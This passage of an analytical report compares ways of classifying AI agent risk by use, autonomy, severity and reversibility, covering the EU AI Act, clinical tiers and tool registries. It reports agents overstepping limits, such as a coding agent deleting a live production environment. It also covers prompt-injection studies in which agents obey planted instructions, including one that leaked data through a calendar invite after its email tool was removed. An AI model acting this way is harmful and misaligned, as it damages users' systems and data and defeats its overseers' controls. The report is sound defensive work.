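The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them by more than a year for the uses in Annex III and by a year for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
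| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives December 2026 as its start date.

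The high-risk dates are fixed, so late technical standards will not automatically move them. A high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission's draft sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A benefits office that launched its decision-making agent in November 2027 and did not change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk requirements applied.

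### Four tiers for health care

Hospitals need finer distinctions than a single high-risk class. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and proposed four tiers, ordered by increasing potential for harm to patients. The last column gives clinical examples of the tiers.

| Tier | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Administrative and operational work | Moving an appointment |
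| R1 | Information for patients | Explaining how to prepare for a blood test |
| R2 | Support for clinical decisions | Suggesting a new dose to a physician |
| R3 | Direct intervention or time-critical action | Sending a prescription that starts treatment |

Xu and colleagues grade autonomy separately, from A0 to A3. An A0 agent only suggests, an A1 agent drafts for a human to sign off, an A2 agent acts through gates such as policy checks, and an A3 agent completes tasks without approval at each step. A hospital can therefore describe an agent as R3 and A2 without merging the two grades.

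The recommended controls have a gap at the administrative end. They cover A2 for tiers R1 to R3 and A3 for R2 and R3, but neither level for R0. Yet the paper gives A2 as the typical level for hospital automation, which includes scheduling, so a hospital whose scheduling agent acts by itself would find no recommended controls for it. The tiers are also a proposal, not a finding about which uses have harmed patients. Of the studies reviewed, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks and 38 on simulations, while only six were pilot deployments and six were prospective studies in live care.

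European law would probably split the clinic's agent along similar lines. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which could make it high-risk through Annex I. Nannini and colleagues label health care agents high-risk "by definition" in their table of agent types, and include scheduling among those agents' actions. Elsewhere they say the classification depends on whether the agent's intended purpose meets the definition of a medical device, which is the better reading. An agent that only moved appointments would probably fall outside that definition.

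### The argument for classifying by use

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. The severity of an error depends largely on whose interests the record governs.
2. An agent's use shows whose interests those are, and outsiders can see the use before anything goes wrong.
3. Laws for particular sectors already sort by use, so regulators can build on them.
4. Therefore, regulators should assign the strictest controls by use.

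The claim about severity is the strongest part of the case for classifying by use. Suppose an agent changes one field from "active" to "closed". In a marketing database, this stops someone's newsletter, but in a benefits file it may cut off a family's income, even though the tool call and the degree of supervision could be identical. The European Commission gives a similar reason for including benefits in Annex III, noting that applicants typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority.

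A list of uses only approximates severity, though. The Commission excludes tax remission from the entry on benefits because it is not a benefit or service as such, even though it may support people financially. A person wrongly refused €2,000 is as badly off whether the money was tax relief or housing benefit. Uses that are not on the list can also cause serious harm. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. In Nannini and colleagues' table, coding agents are subject to transparency and cybersecurity rules but are not classed as high-risk.

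An agent's use is easier for a regulator to see than its autonomy level, because the regulator can read a sales page and a manual without inspecting code or running the agent. But the provider writes these documents, and they show only the use it declares. The provider also classifies its own system, under the supervision of national authorities. A regulator could learn from the manual that a company sold an agent for scheduling, but not that a clinic's staff now use it to edit medication lists.

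Sector law does already classify by use. Europe regulates medical software according to its purpose, and the dispute over Doctronic in Utah depended on whether renewing a prescription is a medical decision. Regulators who know the field can judge an error in context. Existing practice shows that classifying by use is workable, but not that it measures risk well. Classifying by use can also put one agent under several laws. Nannini and colleagues note that a finance agent may come under data protection law for the invoices it reads, the AI Act if it assesses a person's credit, and investment law if it gives investment advice.

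Even if every premise is true, the conclusion needs a limit, because an agent's use is a poor guide to how likely it is to cause harm. An agent that gets one benefits decision in 10,000 wrong is in the same class as one that gets one in 20 wrong.

### Agents with no single purpose

Many agents have no particular use when they go on sale. Suppose a company sells an agent that reads email, edits spreadsheets and updates databases. A florist could use it to order tulips, and a benefits office could use it to decide claims.

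The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product. If the provider describes a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this standard may be hard to meet, since many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment or public sector decisions. Another firm, William Fry, notes that one high-risk function within a broad purpose makes the whole system high-risk.

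This leaves the provider with what Nannini and colleagues call a classification dilemma. It can restrict the agent's purpose by contract and by technical means, or it can build for the most demanding use it can foresee. If it builds for the most demanding use, the florist's agent and the benefits office's agent are both high-risk, and the class no longer separates them. If it restricts the purpose only by contract, the agent is classed as low-risk, but customers can still do what the contract forbids. Technical limits are better because an agent that cannot connect to a benefits database cannot change a claimant's file there.

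Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that ignores the limits and changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That puts responsibility on the organisation that chose the new use, but it may lack the knowledge to carry out those duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model suppliers, system builders and the organisations that use the systems. A benefits office may have no way to find out how the model behaved in testing.

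### Uses that shift during a session

Article 25 works best when somebody decides to change a system's purpose, but an agent's purpose can change over a few requests. Suppose a bank gives its staff an office agent and forbids them to use it for credit decisions. A loan officer asks it to summarise some applicants' emails, then to compare their incomes, and then to rank them by how likely they are to repay. Ranking them this way is an evaluation of creditworthiness, although nobody at the bank approved a new use.

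Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a related problem with privacy. The Act's data rules are written for providers that assemble their data before the system goes live, but agents keep taking in data across contexts that users would normally keep apart. Later processing then can't be judged against a single "original purpose". Their argument is about data protection, but it also applies to classification, because a class fixed before sale depends on the agent's purpose staying the same.

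They also doubt that the duties attached to a high-risk class fit agents well. The Act requires accuracy, which assumes there is a correct answer. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct allocation. They conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They propose technical standards that deal with agents explicitly and more guidance from the EU's AI Office, both of which would leave classification by use in place.

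Nannini and colleagues suggest a way to track an agent's use as it changes. Software would match each action the agent proposes to a type of decision, and each type of decision would belong to a business process within a wider field. The action would take on the risk labels of its decision type, process and field, and the software would combine these with live information, such as the model's confidence, to choose the right oversight. At the bank, ranking the applicants would count as credit assessment and bring stricter checks, even though the session began with email. The proposal depends on the software recognising the decision correctly, which would be hard if the loan officer asked only for "the strongest applications". It also bases much of the classification on the individual action rather than the use.

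### Administrative agents and clinical harm

Xu and colleagues consider the main risks of administrative agents to be "operational and legal rather than clinical". That is plausible for billing reports but less so for the clinic's agent, which could postpone a chemotherapy session or delete the only chart that mentions an allergy. Both tasks sound administrative, so a clinic that relied on the label would place them in R0.

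A defender of use-based classes can reply that the clinic described the use badly. It could put scheduling for cancer patients in a higher tier than scheduling for routine check-ups. The Commission's draft similarly treats a system that prioritises home-care hours for a public authority as high-risk, because the order affects who gets care. This helps when somebody can foresee how an administrative record will affect treatment, which would have been hard in the case of the missing blood thinner.

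This reply is harder to defend for duplicate charts. The AI Act includes detecting duplicates among its examples of narrow procedural tasks. In an example about visa files, the European Commission would let an exempt system mark exact duplicates, provided that it does not filter out or hide documents. If the clinic's agent only marks a chart as a duplicate, a clinician can still compare the two and find the allergy, but if the agent deletes the chart, the allergy may be gone. The clinic would describe the use as tidying charts in either case.

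## Classifying each action by severity and reversibility

A scheme that classifies single actions can treat marking a duplicate chart differently from deleting it, because the two are separate tool calls even though they serve the same use. The main argument for such schemes is that one use mixes harmless steps with serious ones. To renew a prescription, the clinic's agent may read a chart a dozen times, draft a note and send one order to the pharmacy. If the whole use has a single class, the clinic must either approve every read or let the agent send the order without approval.

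*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action, from those with no side effects to those that extend the agent's own powers, such as creating other agents. Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read poses less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. An autonomy scale would reverse this ranking. Action classes are also easy to inspect, because banks already use access rights and application permissions to control who may do what. An examiner can compare an agent's classes with those settings and with its past tool calls.

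Software outside the model has to apply the classes, since agents do not seem to take more care when more is at stake. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with planted instructions that did not come from the person who set the task. On average, agents complied in 46% of runs when the instruction was reversible and in 45% when it moved money or credentials. The two groups used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough.

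### Two orders for six actions

Severity and reversibility are easy to confuse, because the worst errors are often permanent. The table ranks the clinic's six actions separately by severity and reversibility. The rankings are based on a stable patient, a chart system that keeps old versions of medication lists but no backups of deleted charts, and a model that runs inside the clinic. Another clinic might rank the actions differently.

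| Action | Severity of an error (1 = worst) | Difficulty of reversal (1 = hardest) | What reversal involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a prescription | 1 | 2 | The clinic can cancel the order, but only until the patient takes the drug |
| Change a medication list | 2 | 4 | Someone writes the old list back |
| Delete a duplicate chart | 3 | 1 | Nothing can restore the chart |
| Move an appointment | 4 | 3 | Another patient may have taken the old slot |
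| Draft a note | 5 | 5 | A clinician discards the draft |
| Read a chart | 6 | 6 | The record has not changed |

If the clinic used reversibility alone to decide which actions need human approval, a person might have to approve every moved appointment while the agent edited medication lists freely. The clinic might let the agent delete duplicate charts without approval if it considered only severity, since most duplicates contain nothing that the other chart lacks.

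In *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, kidney specialists Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) propose a severity order much like this one. An agent could monitor laboratory values and draft documents automatically, but a clinician would have to confirm any medication change it proposed. Clinicians would still make decisions such as starting immunosuppressive treatment. The paper is a roadmap and doesn't test whether these limits prevent harm.

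Reversal also limits harm only from the moment somebody notices the error:

harm of an error = harm per day × days until repair + harm that no repair removes

Suppose a wrong medication list does 2 units of harm a day, and permanently deleting a chart does 20 units in total. If a pharmacist spots the wrong list after two days, it has done 4 units of harm, a fifth as much as the deletion. If nobody spots it for 30 days, it has done 60 units, three times as much as the deletion. An easily reversed action is therefore safe to leave unsupervised only if someone is likely to find the error soon.

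### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's guidance, scored each type of IT ticket for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review when it replaced its ticketing system with an agent. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and carry it out |
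| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

When a connection between two systems fails, the agent checks the logs, queries both systems, identifies a probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. For every tier 1 action, the agent stores its reasoning and a confidence score, which a reviewer audits biweekly. Dayos may let the agent do some tier 3 work as safeguards improve.

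The company reports that the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. The case includes no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the tiers separate risky tickets from safe ones. The boundary between access requests (tier 1) and permission changes (tier 3) looks doubtful, because both can give a person access to a system. Revoking the access restores the setting but doesn't recover any files the person has copied. The user's confirmation offers little protection, because an impostor who requests a password reset will also confirm it.

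Dayos's tiers also assume that more severe errors are harder to reverse, so none of them fits the clinic's medication list, where an error is serious but easy to reverse. A cautious clinic could score severity and reversibility separately and apply the stricter result, which would put a gate on medication lists, prescriptions and deletions.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, combines the two differently, in a scale for grading what a hijacked agent did. Its seven levels run as follows:

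- L0: no harmful effect
- L1: a harmful attempt that a control blocked
- L2: a reversible action that affects only the user
- L3: an irreversible action that affects only the user
- L4: an effect on another party or on shared data
- L5: an action that gives someone new access
- L6: a chain of harmful actions, each worse than the last

The scale caught a leak that a simple count of successful attacks had missed. When a defence removed the email tool from an agent built on GPT-4o mini, the benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent still reached the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email. Owiredu-Ashley's software checked for the address in any tool call that could have an effect, and graded the run L4. A clinic that restricts "send a message" would also need to restrict every other tool that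 can carry a message out.

The order of the levels is a choice, however. An unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider ranks above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a file, though many users would consider losing the file worse.

### Five reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify actions by reversibility alone in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November, but they say this should not replace a judgement of severity. Each of their five classes has a suggested policy, and the last column applies the classes to the clinic.

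| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No change outside the agent | Act alone | Read a chart |
| R1 | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | Draft a note |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Move an appointment |
| R3 | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Reset a colleague's password |
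| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act without authorisation | Send a prescription, or delete a chart that has no backup |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. The earlier state is on record in full, in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
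3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to the medication list can fail each of the three conditions. A log that records "list edited at 10:14" does not preserve the old list. Even if the log does preserve it, the agent may still lack permission to overwrite an entry that a physician has signed. And once an outside pharmacy has checked a new drug against the wrong list, restoring the old one does not undo that check. The classes cannot be used alone, because an edit that meets all three conditions belongs in R1, where the agent may make it without being asked, even though it ranks second of six for severity.

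The third condition also explains why disclosure goes straight to R4. A sender may be able to delete a message but cannot make a reader forget it, and a backup doesn't help because the sender never lost the information. Waghmare and Sufi apply this to actions whose purpose is to deliver content to outsiders. When a notification is only a side effect, they classify the underlying change, so moving an appointment would not be rated R4 just because the patient automatically gets a text. They concede that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

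The software treats any call it does not recognise as R4. A new tool is therefore inconvenient to use until someone classifies it, but forgetting to classify one leads to an unnecessary approval request rather than an unsupervised deletion. An organisation can lower the class of any call except a disclosure if it records a reason. The clinic could lower deletion to R1 by saving a copy of the chart and confirming it before each call, and the call would return to R4 whenever the copy failed. The later section on undoing an agent's changes discusses whether such copies work in practice.

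An action's class also depends on the details of the tool call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which uses a similar four-tier scale, puts a narrow read and a bulk export in different tiers even when both use the same tool. If the clinic's rule named only the tool, it would treat opening one chart and exporting all of them as the same action.

### Tool hints and a registry of 536 tools

Somebody has to assign a class to every tool. Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. The company that offers a tool can attach four yes-or-no hints to it:

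- whether it only reads
- whether its changes are destructive
- whether repeating the same call is safe
- whether it reaches outside systems

Many providers supply no hints, in which case an agent's software should assume the worst about all four properties. According to the standard's maintainers, the hints mostly help software decide when to show a confirmation prompt (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They do not enforce anything. A malicious provider can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so developers should rely on a hint only if they trust its source.

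Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own classes. They used AI assistance to build a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They labelled 333 tools R0, 115 R4, and the other 88 as one of the three classes between. They then used a fixed rule to convert the hints into classes, and could compare the two labels for 481 tools. The labels differed for 118, about a quarter. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of these and the more lenient one for 33.

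Some of this gap was inevitable because no combination of hints can express compensation, such as a refund, so all 13 comparable R2 tools differed. Many of the 118 differences would not change whether a person has to approve the call. For 20 tools, following the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry required, and for 41 it would have added an approval that the registry did not require.

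It is unclear which labels were right. Sufi reviewed 150 of the registry's tools and rated 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the registry's, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The review was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches proposed by an AI system. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy. But if a co-author who had the definitions disagreed with the registry's labels about half the time, two hospitals would probably classify the same tool differently.

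The disagreement was greatest for R1, which matters most for autonomy because it is the only class that lets an agent change something without asking first. Sufi's ratings matched 28 of 34 R0 labels and 30 of 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. He rated the other 30 more strictly, often because of different assumptions about who might have seen the change or who could reverse it.

### Replaying recorded attacks

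Waghmare and Sufi also tested their classes on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, an attacker hid instructions in material the agent would read. The other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. Their software went through each log, without rerunning any agent, and marked the calls at which a given rule would have paused for approval.

The rule under test added a session guard to the classes. Once an agent has read any data in a session, the guard reclassifies as R4 every later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares this rule with simpler ones.

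| Rule | Attack actions held for approval, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Hold every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

All 11 extra cases in the 29 out of 29 result depend on how the researchers treated web visits. Opening a web page sends a request to an outside server, and the address can carry stolen text, so the session guard counts the visit as a possible leak. When the researchers counted visits as ordinary reads instead, the classes caught the same number of attack actions as the rule that holds every write. The test therefore supports watching web access after an agent has read private data, but it gives little reason to prefer five classes to two.

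The classes also produced nine more approval requests than the rule for writes, an increase of about 0.5%, although the researchers had hoped for fewer. Large reductions seem unlikely because the classes exempt only R1 actions from approval, and only 31 of the 203 tools in the registry that have any effect are in R1. Sufi's review also disputed the R1 labels more than any others.

The analysis has other limits. The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, but the researchers included only the 29 they could tie to a particular action. All the runs used one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark's tools differed from those in the registry, so the researchers had to classify them separately. A pause prevents harm only if the person reviewing the call rejects it, and a replay cannot test whether they would.

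### The reversibility ratio

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use reversibility to describe a whole task. They sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can compensate for, and irreversible ones. A task's reversibility ratio is the share of its tools in the first two classes:

reversibility ratio = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) ÷ all available tools

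Under the assumptions in the earlier table, three of the clinic agent's six tools are of this kind (reading a chart, drafting a note and changing a medication list), so its ratio is 0.5.

The ratio matters when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. If the agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, it can no longer fully satisfy that request. A better model does not help, because it also cannot unsend an email. The remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel an order, or to leave irreversible steps until last.

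Zhai and colleagues also claim that a task with *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that are hard to undo. This does not follow from their definition, because the ratio counts the tools an agent has, not how often it uses them. For a task of 27 calls at the clinic, the formula predicts an average of at least 13.5 such actions. An agent that read charts 25 times, drafted one note and sent one prescription would have taken only one. The clinic could also raise its ratio from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding six read-only tools, but the agent would be just as able to prescribe the wrong drug.

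Their experiment supports the classes better than the ratio. They gave an agent simulated tasks, such as planning an event, at four ratios, then made a request that conflicted with something it had already done. In one case, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. With the researchers' own recovery method, the agent's work scored 3.70 out of 5 at a ratio of 1, 3.06 at 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came when the agent first had any tools whose effects were hard to undo, and lowering the ratio further made little difference.

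### The same action for a sicker patient

An action's risk can change with the circumstances, so a fixed class for each action can be wrong. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, give the example of scheduling a follow-up visit. This is usually low risk, but it becomes riskier if the patient has severe symptoms, recent low blood pressure or rising creatinine, a sign that the kidneys are failing. They propose that the system set the risk level each time, based on the patient's condition, any missing information and the consequences of a mistake.

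The patient's condition changes the severity of an error but not how easily the clinic can move the appointment back. Classifying the action by reversibility would therefore miss this difference. So would any rule based only on the tool call, because the request contains a name and two dates but no clinical information such as a creatinine result.

The software would have to look up the patient's chart before classifying the action, and missing or outdated records could lead it to assign the wrong class. If the last blood test is six months old, a patient with failing kidneys can look healthy on the chart. Zhu and colleagues propose blocking or downgrading a treatment recommendation when essential data are missing, and the clinic could similarly require approval before the software moves the appointment of any patient without recent results. Their framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet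 tested whether such a system would assign the right levels.

### Harmless steps that add up

A series of low-risk actions can do serious harm. If the clinic's agent postpones the same follow-up by a week five times, each change is small and easy to reverse, but the patient is seen five weeks late. Owiredu-Ashley's top level, L6, covers a chain of actions only when each action is worse than the one before. Even these chains are hard to recognise. When three leading AI models graded the recorded attacks, they rated every L6 chain as L4 because they judged it by its worst visible step.

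Combining tools can also create a risk that none of them poses alone. Model Context Protocol's maintainers cite a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. An attacker could hide an instruction in a message to the clinic, and the agent might then read a patient's chart and send it out. The maintainers argue that the risk of an email search tool depends on what else the agent can do in that session.

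Waghmare and Sufi's session guard is one answer, but it would miss five postponements in five separate sessions. Splitting the work among several agents makes the problem worse because, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out, together they can carry out an action that none could perform alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) instead scores the whole agent, counting chained workflows and gradual accumulation as risk factors alongside reversibility. This accounts for sequences but loses the advantage of treating a read and a prescription differently.

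### When reading does the harm

Most of these schemes put reading in their lowest class. Owiredu-Ashley fixes read-only tools at L0, and Zhai and colleagues say that a read never needs undoing. A read leaves nothing to undo in the record, but it can harm the person the record describes. If a receptionist asks the clinic's agent for a neighbour's HIV result, the harm is complete when the answer appears on the screen.

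*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adjusts an agent's risk rating for the data it can reach, which can raise the rating of a read-only agent considerably. The clinic could do the same for individual reads. Opening the chart of a patient with an appointment that day might need no approval, while opening any other chart might require a reason, and exporting many charts at once would go to a human for approval.

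## Which classification tracks risk better

A rule that lets an agent open one chart but holds a bulk export for approval is a small classification in itself, and it may be a good or a bad one. A good classification should pass three tests:

- It separates high expected harm from low.
- Different people who classify the same agent or action reach the same answer.
- The class still holds when the agent leaves its assigned task.

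None of the studies below measured how much harm agents did under each classification, so the comparison has to rely on arithmetic, usage data and tests of how well people agree.

### Harm per action

The earlier formulas for expected harm left out reversal. Adding it gives the expected harm of a single action:

harm per action = p × (1 − g) × (1 − r) × S

Here p is the chance that the agent gets the action wrong, g is the share of errors that an approval gate catches, r is the share of the harm that reversal undoes, and S is the severity of an error that nobody catches or reverses. The figures below are invented and assume the same error rate for every action by the clinic's agent.

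| Input | Move an appointment, no gate | Send a prescription, with gate | Send a prescription, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| g | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| S | $50 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Harm per action | $0.10 | $108 | $360 |

A physician-approved prescription carries 1,080 times the expected harm of an appointment that the agent reschedules on its own, but an autonomy scale would rank the appointment as riskier.

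Supervision can't offset a difference in risk this large. Even if the agent got every appointment wrong, the expected harm would be only $5 per change. For physician review to reduce the expected harm to ten cents per prescription, the physician could miss no more than one error in 3,600.

At least in principle, enough low-harm actions can add up to the same expected harm as a few high-harm ones. If the agent sends 20 gated prescriptions a day, the expected daily harm is $2,160, the same as from 21,600 appointment changes. No clinic moves that many appointments, but a booking company that serves thousands of clinics might. A risk class based on single actions therefore needs some limit on how often the agent may take them.

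The result depends on how much the invented numbers vary. Severity differs by a factor of 400 between the two actions, while the gate changes the harm of a prescription by a factor of only 3.3. If a company had 50 agents that all paid similar invoices, it would learn more from finding out which ones pay without approval, since they all do the same task. Classifying by task should work better where severity varies a lot, as it does across a hospital or a government department, and classifying by autonomy should work better among agents that do the same job.

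The formula also uses averages that can mislead. An S of $20,000 could describe many moderate injuries or a few deaths. A single value for g assumes that physicians catch serious errors as often as trivial ones. If they mostly catch typing mistakes and miss drug interactions, the true figure for a gated prescription is above $108. Errors can also occur in clusters. At a rate of 2%, the clinic would expect one wrong prescription every two or three days, but the dose-doubling fault described earlier would produce 20 in one day.

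### What autonomy changes and what the task changes

According to the earlier section on autonomy levels, autonomy raises the number of actions, the error rate and the share of errors nobody catches. The table also covers reversal and compares the effects of the task with those of autonomy.

| Input | Effect of more autonomy | Effect of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | The agent no longer waits for people | Demand sets a ceiling |
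| Error rate (p) | The agent may choose unexpected steps | Harder tasks produce more errors |
| Errors caught (g) | Fewer people check before the action | Some errors are harder to spot |
| Harm undone (r) | People may notice the error later | Some effects are permanent |
| Severity (S) | No direct effect | Determines who suffers and how badly |

The task affects all five inputs, while autonomy directly affects all but severity, the input that varies most in the clinic example.

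The clinic also has to decide whether to classify prescribing by the $108 figure, with a gate, or the $360 figure, without one. Using $108 is circular, because a good enough gate would move prescribing into a lenient class that doesn't require a gate, and without the gate the harm would return to $360. It makes more sense to use the $360 figure to decide whether prescribing needs a gate, and the $108 figure to check whether the gate is good enough.

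On this approach, the clinic classifies the task first, then chooses the approval part of the autonomy level. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design choice. IMDA gives similar advice for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, recommending that its autonomy be set according to how sensitive the data is and how critical the task is.

Some aspects of autonomy still belong in the first calculation, because an agent that plans its own steps may have a higher error rate than one that follows a script, whether or not anyone approves the result.

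### Nearly a million tool calls

If autonomy tracked risk well, the most autonomous actions in real use would also tend to be the riskiest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the largest set of evidence on this. It draws on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other organisations' software uses to access Claude models.

Claude itself scored each call from 1 to 10 on risk and on autonomy, using the surrounding instructions and conversation as context. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

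| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |
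| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Most clusters had low risk scores, but their autonomy scores varied widely. Few combined high risk with high autonomy. The cluster involving access key theft scored high on both, but Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters come from security tests. If an organisation assigned controls by autonomy, system monitoring would get much stricter ones than medical records.

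Anthropic's post plots risk scores against autonomy scores but gives no correlation coefficient. The scores of the ten example clusters in its table have a correlation of about −0.47, but this is not evidence that autonomous agents are safer. The table includes only clusters that scored high on risk or autonomy, and leaving out the many that scored low on both tends to produce a negative correlation even where none exists.

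The risk score measures how severe the consequences would be if an action went wrong, but not how likely the action is to go wrong. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that autonomy is a reliable proxy for severity, but it cannot show whether autonomous agents make more mistakes.

There are also reasons to be careful with model-assigned scores. The researchers gave Claude no rigid criteria for each level, and they treat the scores as useful for comparing actions rather than as measurements. Claude produced both scores from the same context, so one misunderstanding could distort both. The risk score for cryptocurrency trading looks oddly low compared with the score for displaying a medical record, but Anthropic cannot tell whether any of the trades were real because privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data.

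Estimates of autonomy can be wrong in both directions. Claude judged that 73% of calls had a human involved in some way, but manual checks showed that it sometimes saw a human where there was none. It can also miss human involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Tasks in PhysicianBench, the medical records test described earlier, took 27 tool calls on average, so a rate of 0.8% per call would mean roughly one irreversible action for every five tasks. The rate could also be higher in a clinic or a benefits office, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and long coding sessions with many repeated edits contribute more calls to the sample than short jobs do. The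 researchers could not link calls into sessions, so they would have missed a run of reversible steps with a permanent result.

Autonomy and task are also hard to separate. A human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If complex tasks produce more errors, as IMDA assumes, agents are making more mistakes in the work that people check least. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the drop in human involvement: approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and experienced users may give agents both harder work and more freedom.

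### Whether people agree on the class

A classification that separates risks well on paper is of little use if two assessors put the same agent in different classes. The best evidence on this predates today's agents. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, reported an experiment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in which 361 members of the American public made 1,831 classifications. Each person used one of four frameworks, assigned at random, to classify real systems from short descriptions. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit scorer and a tool that predicts drug interactions.

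Three of the frameworks asked only about autonomy and impact. Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. The best of these three frameworks gave these results:

| Measure | Impact | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that received a consistent level | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Average share of answers that matched the experts' | 73% | 48% |

Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would have matched the experts about a third of the time. People judging autonomy matched them only slightly more often.

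People agreed more often about autonomy when the levels were called "perception", "decision" and "action" than when they were called "high", "medium" and "low". They also did better with a summary of the framework in front of them. But people could still agree on a wrong answer. Under the fourth framework, 76% of people gave the drug interaction tool medium autonomy, while the experts had rated it low.

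The experiment supports classifying by impact, but in a rather specific situation. The participants were not auditors, the descriptions were brief, and none of the systems was a language model with tools. The experts disagreed with each other on some answers, so Aiken gives more weight to consistency than to accuracy.

Assessors who can inspect a system may find its autonomy easier to classify than its task. In the code inspection described in the section on autonomy levels, raters agreed more about human involvement than about the actions an agent could take. The code shows the setting for human approval directly, but an agent's possible actions may depend on tools defined elsewhere. Without that access, someone who reads that a system approves loans can guess that errors will hurt people but can't tell how often an employee steps in.

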